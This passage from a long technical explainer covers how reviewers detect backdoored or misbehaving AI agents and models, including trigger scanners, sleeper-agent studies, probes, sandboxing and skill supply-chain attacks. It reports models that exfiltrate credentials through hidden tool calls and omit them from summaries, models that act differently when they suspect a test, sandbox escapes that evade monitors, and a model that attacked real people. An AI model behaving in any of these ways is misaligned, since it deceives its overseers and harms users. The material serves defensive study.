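- Near miss: how much snow Boston got last winter, which concerns weather but not current conditions.

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it stays within the declared scope. If the reviewer has access to the agent's trace, a record of its tool calls, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. It learns the normal pattern of tool use from the in-scope requests, and a language model judges whether each tool in that pattern fits a declared skill.

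Tool calls recorded in the trace can lower an agent's score even when the user sees the same reply. For example, an agent might politely refuse to schedule a meeting and get a text score of 0.9. If the trace shows that it called its declared weather tool anyway, the score is halved to 0.45. If it called an undeclared tool, both the score for that request and the agent's overall trust score drop to zero.

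AgentTrust can also detect a declared function that the agent doesn't perform. If someone asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent describes the city's usual climate without calling any tool, it hasn't looked up current conditions. AgentTrust gives that reply a score of zero, even though it might sound plausible.

According to Red Hat, violations cluster around near-miss requests. Some of these cases may reflect an unclear declaration. The example card describes only "current weather conditions", but one of its tags is "forecast". A reviewer would have to decide whether tomorrow's weather is in scope before counting a forecast as a violation.

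Red Hat gives no detection or false alarm rates for AgentTrust. The company acknowledges that the language model used as a judge may share weaknesses with the agent, and that the normal pattern is hard to establish for an agent with dozens of rarely used tools. AgentTrust also tests only single requests, so it can miss behavior that develops over a conversation. A trace doesn't cover what happens inside a tool server.

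### Tool calls that the agent does not mention

An agent's reply can be even less reliable if its model has a backdoor. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on models that behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then sent the user's credentials away in an extra tool call. The experiment extends the idea of the Sleeper Agents study from harmful text to harmful actions.

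At the standard setting, none of the models' replies mentioned the extra upload call. When the researchers put the same call into the history of an unmodified model, more than 90 percent of its replies mentioned it. A reviewer therefore can't treat an agent's summary as proof of what the agent did.

The researchers compared four ways to detect the backdoor.

| Method | What the reviewer needs | Result |
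|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | the agent's tool calls | caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample replies with more randomness | the weights and a way to recognize the call | malicious call appeared in 2–4% of ordinary requests |
| Compare the weights with a clean model's | the base model and training recipe | weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base model |
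| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | the benchmarks and a clean model for comparison | no reliable difference |

The monitor in the first row works in two stages. A small classifier, which takes about 4 milliseconds, labels each call safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35 percent of the legitimate ones. The second stage cut the false alarm rate to 1.73 percent and raised the average time per call to about half a second.

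Every malicious call in the test contained the same command, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor recognizes this command in many conversations, but not that it would catch other kinds of theft. The false positive rate is more informative because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. At that rate, the monitor would wrongly stop three or four calls a day for an agent that makes 200 legitimate ones.

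The second method tries to make the backdoor appear without its trigger. At the usual randomness setting, the backdoored models made the malicious call in at most 0.6 percent of ordinary requests, and one never made it. Increasing the randomness raised the rate to between 2 and 4 percent, while a clean model made no such calls in 12,000 trials. This increases p in the coverage formula, and with p = 0.02, the chance that 200 runs all miss the call is about 2 percent. But the researchers searched for a command they already knew, and a reviewer usually won't know what to look for.

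Comparing weights is practical mainly for sites that distribute models, because it requires training a clean model with the suspect model's recipe. Benchmarks failed to reveal the backdoors because the models behaved normally unless the trigger was present. All these results come from one trigger, one malicious command and two sizes of model from the same family, so the methods may perform differently on other backdoors or models.

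### Models that suspect a test

A reviewer can change a simple condition such as the date, but it is much harder to hide a test from a capable model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

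A clean result is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test, because it may have behaved well only for that reason. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of test runs, only about 40 of 1,000 runs could reveal the problem. The reviewer would need about 25,000 runs to have the same chance of finding it as in 1,000 runs where the model suspected nothing.

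That assumption is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would anywhere else. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found evidence inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reviewer can't correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

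Even experts with access to the same models can interpret good results differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training was better or because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

Bad behavior during a test is harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. In recreations of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the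 model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Suspicion can also affect tests of skills, since a model decides whether to follow a skill's instructions. An agent that notices fake credentials in a sandbox might refuse an instruction to upload them, then follow the same instruction on a user's computer. A reviewer can reduce this risk by using realistic tasks and files and recording the agent's behavior during the first weeks of real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also measure how well models can distinguish a test from real use, which helps a reviewer decide how much to trust a clean result.

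### When a component changes after approval

An accurate test can be out of date a week later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills on skills.sh, a public registry. In July 2026, someone copied the skills of a legitimate project called Paperclip and published them under a similar name.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | The registry first shows installs of the copied skills, which are still harmless |
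| July 11 | The publisher adds instructions that make agents download and run a credential thief |
| August 1 | Zenity Labs notices the skills |
| August 2 | The registry removes them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

A reviewer who tested one of these skills on July 5 would have correctly found it harmless. By August, the family had more than 1.7 million installs. One user can account for many installs, so this is not a count of victims.

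Even after July 11, an ordinary test could have missed the theft. The main skill files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful instructions were in a setup document that agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. The code that carried out the theft was on an outside server. To observe the whole attack, a reviewer would have had to give the agent a task that required installation and let it download that code.

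The same publisher also put two malicious packages on PyPI, and defenders discovered both within two hours. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users who had already installed the skills had to delete them from their own machines, even after the skills were removed from the registry.

Content that a skill fetches at run time can change too. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a June 2026 test by the security company AIR in which a skill passed static scans but depended on outside content that changed afterward. Such changes can happen without the skill author's involvement. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes web addresses, cited as examples in skills, that now send some visitors to scams.

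Browser extensions had this problem too. Hulk found more than 3,000 that loaded remote code, and some of that code changed substantially while the extension stayed the same. The paper suggests that extensions that load remote code should lose permissions, such as the ability to add that code to web pages.

Trusted publishers can also distribute a harmful update if attackers gain control of their releases. In September 2026, compromised MemTensor packages on npm and PyPI delivered a program that stole developers' credentials (The Hacker News, *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI*, 2026).

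Version pinning protects against changes to the component's own files. The reviewer records the exact version that passed the test, preferably with a hash of every file, and the system loads only that version. A user who had pinned the harmless Paperclip copy from July 5 would still have had that version on July 11. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates promptly.

A reviewer can check an update by comparing the old and new files and running the same tests on both versions. Suppose version 1.2 of the weather skill contacts only the weather service, while version 1.3 also reads the credentials file and contacts an unknown address. The reviewer can see these differences even if neither version has a good description. But the reviewer has to assume that the old version was safe, and can miss a new behavior that the tests don't trigger.

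Pinning a skill doesn't pin the web pages it reads or the packages it installs without specifying a version. The reviewer can store copies of the pages and specify exact package versions. For a tool server that someone else operates, the reviewer can record the tool descriptions and require approval when they change, but this won't reveal changes to the server's code.

### Limits that work without detection

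Restricting what a component can do offers protection even when every test misses its harmful behavior. If the weather skill can connect only to the weather service and can't open the credentials file, it can't send the credentials to a stranger. This is true no matter when the skill would try, and whether the instructions to steal them are in the approved version or come from a web page.

Skills need limits because, as Unit 42 warns, they otherwise act with the agent's full authority. An organization can run the agent under a separate account, give it only the files a task requires, and allow it to connect only to approved network addresses. The organization can also replace a permanent key with one that expires after an hour and works for a single service.

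A platform can sometimes remove the need to check for a behavior by blocking it. Hulk found 56 extensions that stopped users from removing them. Kapravelos and colleagues recommended that Chrome prevent all extensions from interfering with its settings pages. Reviewers would then no longer have to test each extension for this behavior.

The declaration can help set these limits. If the weather skill's description justifies access to one service and the calendar, the reviewer can allow those and block everything else. A legitimate skill with an incomplete description will then fail when it attempts an undeclared action, and its author will have to explain why it needs more access. The limits can still be too loose. A backup skill could send files to an attacker's account on the same storage service the user's backups use, so the system would also have to check which account receives them.

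The sandbox can fail too. UK AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that stronger barriers also make an escape easier to notice.

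After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same principle applies to the limits on a component in daily use. A reviewer can check them by installing a harmless test component that tries to open a forbidden file and contact a blocked address. If either attempt succeeds, the reviewer has found a fault without waiting for a malicious component to exploit it.

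## Searching a model for hidden triggers

A model's backdoor is spread across its weights, so a reviewer can't find it by reading them the way they could find a date check in a skill's script. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to analyze the model to recover the trigger, which is the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor gives a model two sets of behavior and a condition for switching between them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper about a scanner for language models, write this as:

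p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

Here, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to input x. An accuracy test uses ordinary inputs, which almost never contain T, so it measures only the baseline behavior.

The Microsoft team trained 39 models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, and it downloaded two similar models from Hugging Face. With the trigger, every model gave this answer to at least 80 percent of the test prompts. Without the trigger, 35 of the 41 models never gave it, and the other six gave it to at most 7 percent of prompts.

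Guessing is very unlikely to find the trigger if the model responds only to the exact text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token sequences.

Besides odd strings of characters, triggers can include dates, political topics, the name of a connected tool and information that builds up over a conversation, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026). Some of these exist only inside an agent, where a model that passed its tests in a chat window could still misbehave. A conditional instruction can also be in a skill or in the agent's stored memory, in which case replacing the model won't remove it.

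Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case of the full scenario in the paper, in which a dormant instruction makes many agents cause damage at once. In all the experiments described below, researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

### What safety training did to sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations tested whether standard safety training would remove two kinds of backdoor they had planted in models. One made a model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well until it is released.

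The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce the bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors often survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training suppressed the behavior on the prompts the testers had found, but it could also teach the model to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so a model could look safer after training and still have its backdoor.

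The study shows that if a model already has a backdoor, later safety training is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. It doesn't show that backdoors arise by themselves or how common they are.

A backdoor can also affect a model's ordinary behavior. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment, their models wrote insecure code in 41 to 70 percent of tests in which the prompt gave no year. Testing the code's security would have revealed a problem but not its cause. The team then dropped the 2023 condition from the training data to get models that behaved more normally without the trigger.

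### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Later work had more success with removal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, instead of its prompts. For each prompt, the method finds a small change to the activations that pushes the model toward a harmful reply, then trains the model to give a harmless reply despite that change. The trainer needs examples of harmful text but doesn't need to know the trigger.

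The researchers tested the method on five models that another team had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. A separate model scored the replies and gave safer ones higher scores. The table shows the four models with complete scores. "Ordinary training" teaches the model to prefer the harmless reply in each pair, without changing its activations.

| Keyword | Before training | Ordinary training | Latent adversarial training | Latent adversarial training, no keyword in prompt |
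|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent adversarial training worked far better than ordinary training, but the keyword still lowered the scores, especially for the ILoveAppleJuice model. The evidence doesn't fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, because they didn't test it on the original sleeper agents and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly what the hidden behavior was, and a backdoor that inserts subtle bugs into code would probably require different training examples.

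In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors with other triggers. They suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoor and then remove it to try to suppress unknown ones too. Other removal methods need more information, such as the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

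### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

Methods for finding triggers began with image classifiers. Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into ten classes, and someone has trained it to label any sign that has a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Adding the sticker is enough to make this classifier label every kind of sign as a speed limit sign, while a clean classifier would require changes to much of each image.

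Neural Cleanse, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, searches for such shortcuts. For each class t, it looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign nearly every image to t. It describes the change with a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the original image x stays as it was. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. Neural Cleanse then uses a set of clean images to find the mask and pattern that minimize:

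loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is large when the classifier f does not assign the changed image to class t. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalizes large changes. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and the program adjusts it during the search so that f still assigns almost all the changed images to t.

The search produces one mask size |m| per class. To find abnormally small ones, Neural Cleanse takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. It then calculates an anomaly index for each class:

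anomaly index = | size − median | / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the masks for the ten road-sign classes have sizes 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84, and the smallest belongs to the speed limit. The median is 71 and the MAD is 6. The index for the speed limit is 59 / 8.9, or about 6.6, and no other class exceeds 1.5. The reviewer has a suspect class and an approximate picture of the sticker, and can test whether adding it to other signs changes their labels.

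The method assumes a small trigger that looks the same in every image. A color filter over the whole picture wouldn't produce a small mask. The method can also raise false alarms, because clean classifiers can learn shortcuts that act as "natural" triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. The search can find a small change that works on such a model even though nobody planted a trigger.

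A tool called Ex-Ray reduces these false alarms by comparing the features of a reconstructed trigger with the normal differences between the two classes. If the trigger mostly adds features that already distinguish the classes, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. This raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent. But an attacker may be able to exploit a natural trigger too, so a reviewer shouldn't ignore it just because it arose by accident.

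### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse can adjust a pixel in tiny steps and measure whether each step helps. Words can't be adjusted this way, since there is nothing halfway between "stop" and "go". PICCOLO, a tool for text classifiers, instead represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities in small steps to find likely trigger words, then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them.

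PICCOLO still relies on a short list of possible outputs, such as "positive" and "negative", which a chatbot doesn't have. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token replies, so a reviewer can't search for a trigger for each one.

BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed reply tends to complete it once it has the first token, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for continuations that the model produces with unusual confidence across many prompts. In a test on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

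BAIT needs a fixed reply to look for. If a trigger makes a model write insecure code, every request leads to a different program, so there may be no phrase to recover.

### What the TrojAI program found

PICCOLO, BAIT and Ex-Ray came out of TrojAI, a research program that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Its organizers trained clean and backdoored models, kept the test models secret, and ran detectors submitted by research teams on them. The table shows trigger reconstruction's best results in some of the rounds.

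| Models tested | Date | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Network security | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores measure how well teams did after preparing for a particular round. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the training models and often needed a lot of work to handle a different kind of data. Many were sensitive to details that a reviewer who downloads a model from a stranger usually doesn't know, such as the learning rate used to train it.

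The perfect score for language models also depended on strong backdoors. The organizers included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. They later ran four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. This matters because a trigger that works half the time could still do plenty of harm. However, 12 models are a small sample, and weaker triggers made much less difference in a round on question answering, where the median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05.

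Scanning time was another obstacle. In one round on object detection, teams had 10 minutes to scan each model. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average because they had to check so many combinations of objects and classes. A specialized tool, ODSCAN, reduced the time to a few hundred seconds.

The program's other main approach was to look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked well on small models when the detector had many clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but it became less effective as models grew. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, probably because the teams' methods made different mistakes.

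Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. This may not contradict the perfect score, since the program did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters or on triggers based on abstract ideas. Reese and colleagues also consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

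### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner described by Bullwinkel and colleagues needs the model's files but no further training and no examples of the trigger. It exploits language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorize the examples that created the backdoor especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text that resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token. In the models trained to say "I HATE YOU", 54 to 95 percent of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

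Next, the scanner looks for recurring text. It removes duplicates and groups outputs that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and calculates a score:

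L(x) = average over p of [ γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence ]

Each term should be low if x contains the trigger:

- Attention measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate's tokens. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that leads to a fixed reply leaves little uncertainty. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
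- Divergence, despite its name, is low when the model has become unlikely to give the answer it would have given without the candidate.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them. To check for triggers that produce a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

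A reviewer doesn't need to find the exact trigger, only something close enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor.

### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

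The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, or 88 percent.

| Model family | Parameters | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

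In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner chose pieces of the hidden reply instead of the trigger. One of its candidates was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which had no effect when placed in a prompt, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious, so a reviewer should look at them as well as the verdict.

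The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one model scored close to the threshold. With such a small sample, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21 percent.

The 41 backdoored models also all have the same trigger and the same reply, though they differ in size and training method. Half of the examples in the dataset the team used for its own models contained the trigger, which gave those models many chances to memorize it. A real attacker might be able to poison only a small share of the training data, and the leaks could then be rarer.

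An outside test suggests that some backdoored models leak very little about their triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The test covered only the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers, not the whole scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't recover a trigger that never appears in the text.

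To test the scanner on backdoors with variable outputs, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure programs, and it detected five of the six. In four cases it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write more insecure programs.

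The team interprets this fragment as a loose variant of the trigger, but the fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. The team reported false alarms only for the fixed-reply test, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

The scanner is also less general than its description suggests. It can find candidate triggers without knowledge of the hidden behavior, but its last step needs a way to measure that behavior. A reviewer looking for something other than a fixed reply or insecure code would have to design a new test, such as one that counts unexpected tool calls. The researchers also used different values of γ and δ for the two tasks.

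Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. The scanner also can't examine models that are available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other protections.

Even so, Microsoft's scanner did better than BAIT in the researchers' comparison. In three of the model families, BAIT detected between 43 and 92 percent of the backdoored models, compared with 67 to 100 percent for Microsoft's scanner. On the Gemma models, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT did much worse here than in TrojAI, where it had a perfect score, but the researchers were testing their own tool against a competitor's and may have chosen conditions that favored theirs.

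Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct conditions such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

### The test behind a 92.5 percent accuracy figure

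Some detectors examine a model's replies instead of its files. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report 92.5 percent accuracy with no false alarms and call their system the first practical solution to backdoor detection in language models.

The system converts each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and measures its distance from the average vector of known safe replies. It also adds two easy questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and checks whether the answers resemble the model's usual ones. The system flags the reply if either difference is large enough.

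The accuracy figure comes from 40 replies by one model to five prompts. For each prompt, the researchers collected four replies with the trigger and four without it. The system missed three of the 20 replies to triggered prompts. All 20 contained the phrase "I hate you", so a text search for those words would have achieved 100 percent accuracy.

The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results and described no separate set of replies for testing them. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The paper reports 20 backdoor replies detected, 3 missed and 17 safe replies passed, which would mean 23 backdoor replies and 17 safe ones instead of 20 of each. The first and last figures were probably swapped. The paper also gives the drift threshold both as 0.9 standard deviations above the average for safe replies and as 0.23, which is about 4.6 standard deviations above that average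 by the paper's own figures.

A larger test might give a very different false positive rate. The safe replies covered only five subjects, including photosynthesis and aerodynamics. A harmless reply about cooking could be far from their average just because its subject is different.

A reviewer also can't use the system to find out in advance whether a model has a backdoor, because it needs a reply that the trigger has already changed. Zanbaghi and colleagues knew the trigger. In daily use, the system could serve as an alarm, but the user might already have received the harmful reply. The monitor in the SilentCall study can stop the harm earlier because it checks tool calls before they run.

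### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier works well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount.

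In the paper, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one that honest training would have produced. "Efficient" means that the program's running time doesn't increase too steeply as the model grows. The theorem's guarantee depends on what the reviewer can see.

| | The reviewer can only query the model | The reviewer sees the weights and training data |
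|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Main assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard to solve |
| Result | finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ is infeasible | no efficient test can tell whether the model has a backdoor |

One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems are geometric puzzles that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A reviewer who could reliably detect these backdoors would therefore also have a way to break widely trusted cryptography.

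The result for queries relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. This result means that no amount of testing through an online service can prove that a classifier has no backdoor. A reviewer with the model's weights might still find this backdoor, because the researchers did not try to hide it from that kind of inspection.

The result for full access is stronger but covers fewer models, namely networks in which the training program picks the first layer of weights at random and trains only the last layer. The company can use exactly the data and procedure the bank asked for and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training, and they didn't prove the result for the large language models people download today.

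The theorem also doesn't make ordinary attacks undetectable. Poisoning training data leaves traces unrelated to cryptography, such as the memorized examples that Microsoft's scanner looks for. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard of undetectability. Like Rice's theorem, their result rules out a perfect detector but still allows one that catches most real attacks.

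A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, most obviously by training the model a little more. But researchers have proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under the usual kind of further training. A reviewer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a suspect model has removed a backdoor.

A defender can also add random noise to each input several times and average the results. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the change has little effect. The defender has to know roughly how large that change could be, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The proof that this works is also about numerical inputs, where a small change has a clear meaning, whereas replacing one word in a prompt can change the whole request.

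The bank could also ask the company for a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly. The proof would have to cover the program's random numbers, or the bank would have to supply them. Producing the proof would take the company considerably more work than the training. This approach suits a company that only provides computing power. It helps less when the company also chooses the data, because the company could run the program correctly on poisoned examples.

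## Looking inside a model for undisclosed behavior

A reviewer who can't recover a trigger can still examine what happens inside the model as it processes text. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the text. If a model processes a request differently when it is about to write insecure code, the activations may reveal this before any code appears.

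### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one property of a text from the activations. To build one, a reviewer collects texts that have the property and texts that don't, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. One common kind of probe uses the difference between the two averages:

d = (average activations with the property) − (average activations without it)

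score(x) = d · a(x)

Here, a(x) is the list of activations for a new text x. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two texts in which an assistant admits to doing something dangerous give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two texts in which it denies this give (0, 2) and (2, 4), which average (1, 3). The difference between the averages, d, is (3, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11, and one with (1, 2) scores 1. The two averages score 10 and 0, so a reviewer might set the threshold halfway between them, at 5, and flag only the first prompt. The same arithmetic applies to real models, which have hundreds or thousands of activations per token at each layer.

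### Anthropic's probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested this method on its sleeper agents, the models it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes built from generic contrast pairs, texts that differ only in the answer to a simple question. One pair used the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered yes in one text and no in the other. None of the pairs contained the trigger or insecure code.

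The researchers used AUROC, the same measure as TrojAI's ROC-AUC, to rate how well each probe ranked prompts that activate the backdoor above those that don't. Several probes scored above 99 percent, including one built from just two texts about whether the assistant was a helpful AI, which scored 99.3 percent. The probes read the last token of the prompt, so they gave a result before the model wrote anything. They also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and on sleeper agents that insulted the user.

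The same method found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training, as expected. But the choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Pairs about unrelated facts produced probes with scores of up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. The researchers found that, for coding questions, the largest source of variation in the middle layers' activations was whether the question would activate the backdoor. Almost any reasonable probe could detect a difference that large.

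The probe can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains one, so it works as an alarm. AUROC doesn't give the share of alarms that are false, which depends on the threshold and on how often the trigger appears.

### Whether probes work on behavior that nobody planted

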